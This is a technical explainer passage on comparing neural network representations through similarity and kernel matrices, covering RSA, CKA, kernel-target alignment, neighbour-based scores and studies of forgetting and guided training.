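# Comparing neural networks by their similarity matrices, and the link to kernel theories of learning

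## Representations, similarity matrices and kernels

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems, such as two neural networks or a network and a brain region, organise the same inputs in the same way. To measure it, researchers present the same set of inputs to both systems and record how similar each system's internal responses are for every pair of inputs. This produces one table per system, and the researchers compare the two tables. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish representational similarity, which concerns the layers before the output, from functional similarity, which concerns the outputs themselves. They point out that two networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar representations.

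In learning theory, this kind of table is called a kernel matrix. It helps determine which patterns a learner picks up easily from a set of examples and which it picks up slowly or not at all. So comparing two networks' tables also means, at least in part, comparing what a simple learner could learn from each network's representations.

### Why units do not match one to one

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units that each produce one number, called an activation, so a layer of p units turns one input into a list of p numbers. Stacking a layer's lists for n inputs, called the probe inputs, gives the activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation of the probe inputs. Some layers, such as those of the convolutional networks common in image recognition, produce a grid of numbers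 for each input instead of a list, and researchers usually flatten the grid into a single row before building X.

Training does not fix which unit ends up in which position. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, does not change what the network computes. Two networks could therefore contain identical units in a different order, and comparing them column by column, unit 1 against unit 1, would show little in common.

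If two networks differed only in the order of their units, re-sorting the units would fix the problem. Rotation is harder to handle, because two networks may spread the same information across their units in different mixtures. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a reason to ignore such differences. If a network's starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, then applying a fixed rotation to the activations it trains on doesn't change the distribution of training trajectories. However, rotation matters when the individual axes have meaning, as in the word representations Klabunde and colleagues mention, where a rotation would destroy axes that stand for scales such as "bright" to "dark".

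Finally, two layers may differ in width, and the units of a 500-unit layer cannot be matched one-to-one with those of a 2,000-unit layer.

For example, two networks with two units each might receive three inputs, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Network A passes its inputs through unchanged, so its representation X has the rows (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Network B leaves the first value unchanged and triples the second, so its representation Y has the rows (1,0), (0,3) and (1,3).

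Rotating A's representation by 45 degrees changes its rows to roughly (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). Neither new column matches an old one, but all distances and angles between the three inputs stay the same.

### The table of similarities

Rotating a representation or reordering its units preserves the distances and angles between inputs, so these are a better basis for comparison than individual units. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ determines both. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the representations of inputs i and j, which is the sum over units of the products of their activations. K has n rows and n columns whatever the width of the layer, so networks of different widths give matrices of the same size. Rotating the representation replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and leaves K unchanged because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering the units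 is the special case in which Q is a permutation matrix.

For the two networks in the example the tables are:

| | A: (1,0) | A: (0,1) | A: (1,1) | B: (1,0) | B: (0,1) | B: (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

In network A, the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) have a similarity of zero, and (1,1) is equally similar to both. In network B, the first two still have a similarity of zero, but (1,1) is nine times as similar to (0,1) as to (1,0). Part of that factor comes from the lengths of the vectors that represent the inputs, because a dot product grows with the length of both vectors. Dividing by the lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. In A, the cosine between (1,1) and either of the other inputs is 0.71. In B, it is 0.32 with (1,0) and 0.95 with (0,1), so (1,1) is still more similar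 to (0,1) after correcting for length.

Neuroscientists more often use a dissimilarity matrix, which records how unlike each pair of inputs is. Its entries may be Euclidean distances, which can be computed from the Gram matrix: the squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. In network A, (1,1) is at distance 1 from each of the other inputs, which are 1.41 apart. In network B, (1,1) is still at distance 1 from (0,1), but at distance 3 from (1,0), and the other two are 3.16 apart. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that such a matrix shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down; network B emphasises the difference in the second coordinate.

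Dot products depend on where the zero point lies, while distances do not. If every unit in a layer had a large constant added to its activation, every pair of inputs would look alike in the Gram matrix although nothing had moved relative to anything else. Centring removes this effect. One subtracts from each column of X its mean over the probe inputs, which amounts to replacing K by HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and 1 is a column of n ones. The centred tables, multiplied by 9 to clear the fractions, are:

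| | A: (1,0) | A: (0,1) | A: (1,1) | B: (1,0) | B: (0,1) | B: (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 5 | −4 | −1 | 37 | −20 | −17 |
| (0,1) | −4 | 5 | −1 | −20 | 13 | 7 |
| (1,1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −17 | 7 | 10 |

Each row now sums to zero, and an entry is positive when two inputs lie on the same side of the average. No two inputs do in network A, but in network B (0,1) and (1,1) form a group, with (1,0) on the opposite side. This grouping was much harder to see in the raw table. A centred Gram matrix holds the same information as a table of squared Euclidean distances, since −½HDH turns the distance table D back into HKH. The choice between similarities and distances is therefore partly a convention, though what one does with the entries afterwards can still matter.

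### Kernels

A kernel is a function k that takes two inputs and returns the dot product of their features, k(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′), for some list of features Φ. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) introduces k as a measure of similarity and Φ as its feature map. Any layer of a network defines a kernel, with the layer's activations as the features. The Gram matrix contains this kernel's values for every pair of probe inputs. Because the kernel is defined for all possible inputs, the Gram matrix is a sample of it that depends on which probe inputs are used.

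A similarity matrix K can come from a kernel only if the sum of c_i c_j K_ij over all pairs is at least zero for any numbers c_1 to c_n. Every Gram matrix XXᵀ meets this condition because the sum is the squared length of Xᵀc. Some similarity matrices do not. For example, if P and Q have similarity 0.9, Q and R have similarity 0.9, P and R have similarity 0, and each has similarity 1 with itself, then the numbers 1, −1 and 1 give a sum of −0.6, so no set of vectors has these dot products. Hofmann and colleagues also show the converse, that a symmetric function meeting this condition on every finite set of inputs is a dot product in some feature space. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) states the condition in its now usual form, that the Gram matrix must be symmetric and positive semidefinite.

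Kernels are practical because one can often compute k without writing out the features. For example, let k(x, x′) = (x · x′ + 1)². For the inputs (1,0) and (1,1), the dot product is 1, so the kernel equals 4. This kernel is also the dot product of two vectors of six features: the two squared coordinates, each coordinate times √2, their product times √2, and a constant 1. For the same inputs, the nonzero terms of that dot product are 1 + 2 + 1, which again gives 4. Writing out six features takes little extra work. For other kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so one cannot write out all the features and must compute k directly from the inputs.

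### What a readout can learn depends only on the kernel

The link between the two halves of the subject is a result about ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Freeze a network and write f(x) for the activations of one layer on input x. Give each of n training inputs a target y_i, and look for the weights w of a linear readout that minimise

λ‖w‖² + Σ (y_i − w · f(x_i))²

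where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives λw = Σ (y_i − w · f(x_i)) f(x_i). The best weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs' own activations, w = Xᵀc, and the coefficient c_i is the error left over on input i, divided by λ. Put this back into the equation for the errors and it becomes λc = y − Kc, so that c = (K + λI)⁻¹y. The prediction for a new input x is then

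w · f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where k(x) is the list of similarities between x and each of the training inputs. The activations have dropped out. They affect the prediction only through dot products.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, derived this formula with Lagrange multipliers. They note that statisticians already knew the dual form of ridge regression, and that the formula is also known from kriging, a method of interpolation. Their own interest was in computation. In one test, on Boston house prices, they counted 371,293 parameters for a polynomial kernel of degree 5, but the formula needed only a 401-by-401 matrix because the training set had 401 cases.

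The formula can also be used to compare networks. If two layers have the same kernel, ridge readouts trained on them with the same λ make the same predictions for any targets, even if no unit in one layer resembles a unit in the other. If one kernel is c times the other, the predictions still agree when its λ is also c times as large, which is one reason to ignore differences in overall scale.

Multiplying by a constant cannot turn network A's similarity matrix into network B's. Suppose we train a readout on (1,0) with target +1 and on (0,1) with target −1, using a penalty of λ = 1, and then test it at (1,1). In A, the training inputs have a diagonal Gram matrix with entries 1 and 1, so c = (½, −½). The new input has similarity 1 to both, and the prediction is 0. In B, the diagonal entries are 1 and 9, so c = (½, −1/10). The similarities are also 1 and 9, and the prediction is 0.5 − 0.9 =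 −0.4. The readout on A is therefore undecided, while the readout on B favors (0,1), as the similarity matrices would lead us to expect. This difference depends partly on the penalty. As λ shrinks towards zero, both predictions go to 0, because a readout with no penalty on large weights can undo the tripling. Similarity measures disagree on whether the tripled unit makes B a different representation from A or the same one in other units of measurement.

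All of this holds for a frozen layer, but ordinary training changes the layers. Under certain conditions, a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes the training of the whole network. It is computed from the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters.

### Where the two lines came from

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace back to Locke the question of whether two minds represent the world alike. Locke wondered whether one could ever find out that two people see colours differently. The idea of using similarities to answer the question comes from psychology. Roger Shepard proposed in 1968 that a representation need not resemble the thing it represents, as long as representations relate to each other as the things do. The brain's representation of a square need not be square, but it should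 be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, built a theory of vision on this principle, in which a small number of modules, each tuned to a reference shape, represent a new shape by its similarity to those references.

Laakso and Cottrell brought the idea to artificial networks in the same year, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), to answer a philosophical objection. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had argued, against Paul Churchland, that meaning cannot consist in a position in a network's activation space, because nobody could say whether two networks have the same space without first establishing that their dimensions mean the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell replied that networks can be compared without matching their dimensions, by computing the distances between the activations for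 all pairs of inputs in each network and correlating the two sets of distances.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five colour names. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, trained on the same encoding of the samples, had distances that correlated with one another at 0.934 on average. Their correlation with the distances in the raw input was only about 0.23 for one encoding and 0.33 for another. This is good evidence that width need not matter. The evidence across different encodings is weaker. Networks trained on three of the encodings had correlations above 0.8, but those encodings were already correlated with one another. In a second experiment, networks trained on two less similar encodings correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mostly to shorter training.

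The matching problem was harder in neuroscience, because a brain scan records small volumes of tissue, not the units of a model. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare dissimilarity matrices instead of the activity patterns themselves. These matrices can come from brain scans, electrode recordings or computer models. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used them to compare human visual areas with models, and the method later spread.

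Kernel methods developed separately. In *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017) credit their origin to a group at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control that included Emmanuel Braverman. Support vector machines, a kind of classifier, later made kernel methods popular in machine learning. Later work has connected them to representational similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues remark that representational similarity analysis can itself be seen as moving from incompatible spaces to "kernel-like representations", and Kornblith and colleagues say that their measure accepts any valid kernel, including those equivalent to neural networks.

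Researchers still disagree about what makes two representations alike. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment compare the similarity matrices themselves. Other measures test how closely a rotation, or a less restricted linear map, can match one representation to the other. Following the ridge formula, one could instead judge a representation by what a readout can extract from it, or use the tangent kernel to judge a network by what it would learn from given data. Some researchers doubt that any of these methods establishes that two systems compute in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings about primate vision and deep networks could arise because researchers infer a shared mechanism from similarity scores that do not support that conclusion.

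## Networks are alike when their similarity matrices agree

On one view of representational similarity, only the similarity matrix is worth comparing. Two layers are alike to the extent that their matrices agree for the same probe inputs. The matrix leaves out the order and rotation of the units but keeps everything a ridge readout can use. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues make a similar case for distances in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (2023). The full distance matrix captures what is available to any linear decoder, whereas a decoding analysis shows only whether a linear readout can recover one particular piece of information.

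Comparing two similarity matrices requires a rule for reducing them to a single number. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers settled on different rules, but the two are nearly the same.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by computing a dissimilarity for every pair of probe inputs within each network. Each network's table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so for n inputs only the n(n−1)/2 entries above the diagonal are needed, or 4,950 entries for 100 inputs. The researcher lists these entries for each network and correlates the two lists. A high correlation means that pairs far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

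*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a choice of two functions. An inner function compares two inputs within one network, and an outer function compares the resulting lists from two networks, so RSA is a family of measures. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used Spearman's rank correlation as the outer function, which depends only on the rank order of the entries. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people's brains respond to photographs of scenes, uses Pearson correlation for both functions. It defines the dissimilarity of two inputs as one minus the correlation between their response patterns.

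That inner function is uninformative for the running example, because the correlation between two lists of two numbers can only be 1, −1 or undefined. Squared Euclidean distances work better. For the pairs (1,0)–(0,1), (1,0)–(1,1) and (0,1)–(1,1), the squared distances are 2, 1 and 1 in network A and 10, 9 and 1 in network B. The Pearson correlation between these two lists of distances is 0.59, and the Spearman correlation is 0.87. The cosine, which doesn't subtract the mean first, is 0.91.

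Three pairs are far too few for a stable score, and the choice of outer function can matter much less in real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* reports that replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation in the scene study produced scores across brain regions that correlated with the original ones at 0.99.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products instead of distances. Suppose X and Y are the two representations, with the mean of each column already subtracted. A natural measure of agreement is to multiply each entry of XXᵀ by the corresponding entry of YYᵀ and add up the products. The sum is large when the pairs that one network treats as similar are also similar in the other. Kornblith and colleagues build their measure on an identity for this sum:

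tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

The left side is the sum of products. On the right, ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The identity holds because moving a factor from the end of a trace to the front doesn't change its value. This gives tr(YᵀXXᵀY), which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX.

Each entry of YᵀX is, up to the factor n − 1, the covariance between one unit of the first network and one unit of the second. So comparing how two networks relate the inputs gives the same result as summing the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other.

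In the example, YᵀX has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1, 2), and its squared entries add up to 50/9, or about 5.56. The products of corresponding entries in the previous section's centred tables add up to 450. Each table carries a factor of 9, so dividing by 81 gives 50/9 again.

Dividing the sum by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general form works for any two kernel matrices K and L:

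HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H is the centring matrix. With plain dot products, an HSIC of zero means only that no unit in one network has a linear correlation with any unit in the other. With a sufficiently rich kernel, such as the Gaussian, a true value of zero implies that the two representations are independent.

HSIC isn't yet a usable similarity score, because it grows with the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in one network quadruples it. CKA removes the dependence on scale:

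CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for matrices that are identical up to a constant factor. For dot products it simplifies to ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F). In the example, the norms in the denominator are 1.05 and 6.20, so linear CKA is 5.56/6.54, or 0.85. Tripling one of the two units therefore lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.85. Kornblith and colleagues note that statisticians had used the linear version for decades, under the names RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient.

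The uncentred tables of A and B also happen to have a cosine of 0.85, so the effect of centring is easy to miss here. Adding 10 to every activation in both networks raises the uncentred cosine to 0.998 but leaves the centred score at 0.85.

### Why large components dominate the score

CKA does not give every direction in a representation the same weight. Write λ_i for the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which are proportional to the variance along each principal component, and u_i for the corresponding eigenvectors, which record where the n inputs lie along that component. Let μ_j and v_j be the same for YYᵀ. Kornblith and colleagues show that

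CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√Σλ_i² √Σμ_j²)

The numerator sums comparisons between every component of one network and every component of the other, each weighted by the product of the two components' variances. If two components each have a tenth of the variance of their own network's leading component, a perfect match between them adds a hundredth as much to the numerator as a perfect match between the two leading components.

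In the example, the leading component explains 75% of the variance in A and 93% in B. The squared overlap between the two components is 0.79. This pair contributes 4.90 of the 5.56 in the numerator, or about 88% of the agreement.

Kornblith and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They found that networks trained from different starting weights have similar large components and less similar small ones. In the penultimate layer of a network that sorted images into ten classes, two training runs shared about ten dimensions. Giving every component equal weight instead gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The right choice of weighting depends on which differences between networks a measure should ignore.

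Because of the weighting, two networks can score near 1 even if they differ in a low-variance direction that separates a few rare inputs. The weighting also affected the results of the scene study, where CKA raised the scores of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lowered those of early visual areas. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* attributes these changes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. Across regions, the CKA and RSA scores still correlated at 0.91.

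### Centring makes the two methods coincide

RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, as Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. A correlation of 0.91 is therefore not surprising.

The proof takes two lines. If d is the column of diagonal entries K_ii, and 1 a column of ones, the table of squared distances is

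D = d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ − 2K

Multiplying by H on both sides removes the first two terms, because H subtracts the mean and so turns the column of ones into zeros. This leaves HDH = −2HKH. In network A, for example, the squared distance between (1,0) and (0,1) is 2. Both of their rows in D have a mean of 1, and D as a whole has a mean of 8/9. The centred entry is 2 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = 8/9, which is −2 times the corresponding entry of −4/9 in the centred Gram matrix.

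The factor of −2 appears in both networks' tables, so it does not change the cosine between them. RSA is therefore exactly linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, double centring and a cosine. For networks A and B, centring lowers the RSA cosine from 0.91 to 0.85.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, also gives an example in which the missing centring step matters more. Three stimuli produce a CKA of zero but an uncentred RSA score of about one third. For instance, one network could place the stimuli at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and the other at 1, 1 and −2. The positions are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in one network and 0, 9 and 9 in the other, so their cosine is 18/54, or one third. According to Williams, no arrangement of three points in a plane brings the uncentred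 score below a third. Distances are never negative, so the uncentred score stays positive even when the positions are uncorrelated.

The equivalence does not extend to every kind of RSA. Williams leaves out rank correlations because they are hard to analyse. Pearson correlation between the upper triangles is not equivalent either. It subtracts one overall mean, whereas double centring removes a mean for every row and column, so it gives 0.59 in the example instead of 0.85. Williams also leaves open whether researchers should centre their distance tables. Where the equivalence holds, results proved for one method apply to the other. Williams's example is the existing bounds on how many stimuli are needed to estimate CKA accurately. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also uses the equivalence to apply its theory of CKA to centred RSA.

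### Comparing a network with the labels

The formula also applies to matrices that don't come from networks. *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2001) introduced alignment partly to measure how well a kernel suits a task. For two classes with labels y_i of +1 and −1, the target matrix is yyᵀ. Its entries are +1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two inputs of different classes, as they would be in the similarity matrix of an ideal representation. Kernel-target alignment is the cosine between this matrix and the kernel matrix, yᵀKy / (n‖K‖_F).

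Cristianini and colleagues proved that the alignment measured on a sample concentrates sharply around its expected value. In their experiments, adapting a kernel to the labelled examples also improved its alignment and classification performance on the test set.

Their definition has no centring. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh added it in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), and call the resemblance to the earlier definition "only superficial". If most labels are +1, most entries of yyᵀ are also +1, and adding a large constant to every entry of a kernel can make it match them. Centring removes this constant. They used the centred alignment of several candidate kernels with the labels to decide how to combine the kernels, and several of their algorithms consistently did better than an equal mixture.

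In the running example, when (1,0) is labelled +1 and the other two inputs are labelled −1, the centred alignment is 0.79 for network A and 0.99 for network B. B scores higher because it already groups (0,1) with (1,1). If (0,1) is the odd one out instead, A still scores 0.79, but B falls to 0.35. Neither network is better in general, since B's similarities favour one way of dividing the inputs while A's fit both labellings equally well.

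The terms vary between papers. For instance, *Unsupervised Feature Selection via Self-Supervised HSIC and Elastic Net Regularization* uses "kernel target alignment" for the uncentred cosine between any two kernel matrices, with or without labels.

### From distances to neighbours

Dot products and squared distances give most weight to inputs that are far apart. Using the Gaussian kernel (also called the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel) in the CKA formula shifts the weight towards nearby inputs. Its bandwidth σ sets the distance beyond which two inputs no longer count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling a representation has no effect. Williams shows that this kernel replaces each squared distance with 2 − 2k(x, x′), which rises steeply at first and then levels off at 2. RBF CKA is thus closely related to topological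 RSA, a recent variant that deliberately flattens large distances.

With σ equal to the median distance, RBF CKA between A and B is 0.85, the same as the linear score to two decimals. With σ at a fifth of the median, it is 0.98, because hardly any inputs count as similar to one another in either network, so both similarity matrices are near zero off the diagonal and match closely. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the networks are more alike at close range. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a small bandwidth as emphasising local, nonlinear structure over global geometry, which works only if the probe inputs are dense enough for each one to have close neighbours.

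Mutual k-nearest neighbours goes further and ignores the distances, using only which inputs are nearest to each other. The score is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations, averaged over all probe inputs. Any change that preserves each input's set of k nearest neighbours leaves the score at 1, even if it moves clusters much farther apart. For A and B with k = 1, the nearest neighbour of (1,0) is (1,1) in both networks, and so is that of (0,1). The nearest neighbour of (1,1) is (0,1) in B, but in A (1,0) and (0,1) are tied, so the score is either 1 or 2/3, depending on how one breaks the tie.

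*ReSi* includes a Jaccard version of mutual k-nearest neighbours, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists. If two lists of ten have six inputs in common, mutual k-nearest neighbours gives 0.6 and the Jaccard version gives 6/14, or 0.43. The benchmark also includes a rank version that accounts for the order of the shared neighbours. A hybrid called CKNNA keeps the CKA formula but sums only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. Neighbour scores are widely used as evidence in the debate over whether large models are converging.

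### The layer-matching test

CKA owes much of its popularity to a test that Kornblith and colleagues published in 2019. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. They excluded the output layer.

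| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| CCA, better of two versions | 10.6% |

Linear regression predicts the units of one layer from those of the other. CCA finds the directions in the two layers that correlate best, whatever their variance, and SVCCA does the same after discarding the smallest principal components. CCA did no better than random guessing, which would be right roughly one time in ten. Normalisation accounts for the entire gap between HSIC and CKA. Without it, a layer with large activations can probably score as the most similar to almost any other layer.

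The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most alike. This is plausible for copies of one design, but passing the test doesn't show that the scores are right in other respects. CKA's advantage also depended on the kind of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the measures passed, and two, including a version of CCA, did slightly better than the rest.

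Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA on networks of different designs. In one experiment, they repeated a network's layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. In the network with eight times the depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that these layers added nothing. The researchers checked this with a different method, training a linear classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steadily with depth in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped improving less than halfway through.

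Another comparison used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their early layers were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks, but their later layers differed. Early layers seem to learn features that suit many image tasks.

### Where forgetting happens

Similarity matrices can also compare a network with an earlier version of itself. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA in this way to study why networks lose an old skill when they learn a new one. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on one task and then the other, typically for 30 passes through the data per task. Each network had a shared body and a separate output layer for each task. They used CKA to compare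 each block of layers before and after training on the second task.

In all three families, the blocks near the input hardly changed during the second task, while those near the output changed considerably. A drop in similarity does not show that a layer causes the forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened on the layers directly. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights after the second task raised accuracy on the first task significantly, and by more than resetting the lowest layers did. Two common remedies, replaying old examples and penalising changes to important weights, worked by keeping the higher layers stable.

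One reported exception is a method that makes weight changes orthogonal to what the old task uses, which lets the higher layers change by any amount without the network forgetting that task. CKA correctly located the forgetting in the ordinary case, but a low CKA score alone is not evidence that a network has forgotten anything.

Their explanation of forgetting uses a similarity matrix as well. Suppose that the second task changes only the output weights and leaves the features g below them fixed. A training step then changes the output for an old input x by

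−η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

where η is the step size, the sum runs over the inputs x′ of the new task, ∂L/∂f(x′) is the error signal on x′, and Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of g(x) and g(x′). If the network represents old and new inputs as entirely unlike, Θ is zero and nothing happens to the old outputs. If the two tasks are identical, the old outputs do change, but in the direction the old task would have wanted anyway. Forgetting should therefore be worst in between. To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues blended the images and labels of the second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and forgetting did peak at intermediate blends.

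### Drift during fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied forgetting in language models by comparing two ways of training an existing model further. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Their main language model was Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's performance on unrelated benchmarks much more.

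Benchmark scores can fall for superficial reasons, such as a change in how a model formats its answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' similarity matrices before and after training. They used random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks as probe inputs, and chose pairs of models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. The CKNNA score between the original model and the trained one was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning had changed which paragraphs were close neighbours in the model's representations.

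Shenfeld and colleagues interpret the shift in representations as the source of the forgetting, but their other results make it look more like a symptom. They tested which quantities predicted forgetting across hundreds of training runs of a small network that sorted images of digits and clothing. The size of the change in activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.52 to 0.55). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task, explained 96%. They measured the change in activations as a plain distance, which would increase even if the activations were only rotated, so the result doesn't settle how well CKNNA would have predicted forgetting.

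### Training a network towards another's matrix

All these studies measure similarity after the fact. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, made it part of the training. They paired a network that learns a task badly with a guide, a network of a different design, and added a term to the first network's loss:

loss = task loss + Σ (1 − CKA)

The sum runs over pairs of layers, matched by spreading the guide's layers evenly over those of the guided network. At each step, both networks receive the same batch of 256 inputs, and training adjusts only the guided network to bring its similarity matrices closer to the guide's.

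Some guides had been trained, and others still had their random starting weights. An untrained guide has learned nothing about the task, so whatever it passes on must come from its architecture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the untrained ResNet-18's top five predictions included the right class 0.24% of the time, which is below chance.

| Network in training | Guide | Task and measure | Alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
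|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 blocks | ResNet-18 | ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide blocks | ResNet-18 | ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional, no skip connections | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, top-5 accuracy | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | Copying number sequences, accuracy | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
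| Transformer | Recurrent | Parity of bit strings, accuracy | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | Predicting text, perplexity (lower is better) | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

A trained guide helped in all six cases, and an untrained guide helped in four. In the other two, the differences were within the margin of error. The untrained guide helped more than the trained one for the deep fully connected network and the copying task. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that a random network's matrices are easier to match.

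Subramaniam and colleagues tested whether the extra term only reduces overfitting, in which case any guide would do. They guided one copy of the deep fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer, then measured how often the two copies made mistakes on the same images. The overlap in mistakes between the copies matched the overlap between their guides, so each copy had taken on something specific to its guide.

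Subramaniam and colleagues also removed the guide from the deep fully connected network after 150 training steps, and the network still did not overfit. Guiding the similarity matrices early in training was enough to move the weights to a region from which ordinary training could continue, and the researchers conclude that better starting weights for such networks probably exist. Even with its best guide, this network reached only 13.1%, far below the 89.2% of a trained ResNet-18.

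## Networks are alike when one representation can be mapped onto the other

Comparing similarity matrices fixes in advance which differences between representations count, since rotating a representation never lowers the score. In a rival approach, researchers choose explicitly which transformations to permit. They consider two representations alike if a permitted transformation maps one onto the other, and they measure how close the best permitted transformation comes to doing so.

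Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual classes of maps in a hierarchy. The widest class, affine maps, allows any invertible linear change plus a shift of the origin. It contains the rotations and reflections, which include the permutations of the units. Using mutual information as the measure would allow a still wider class, every invertible function. Kornblith and colleagues think this is too wide to be useful. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so the measure cannot distinguish one pair of layers from another.

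### Any linear map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) permits any invertible linear map. It finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe inputs. It then finds further pairs in the same way, with each sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network, until there are p pairs, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. The score is the average of the pairs' correlations, called the canonical correlations ρ₁ to ρ_p, or of their squares.

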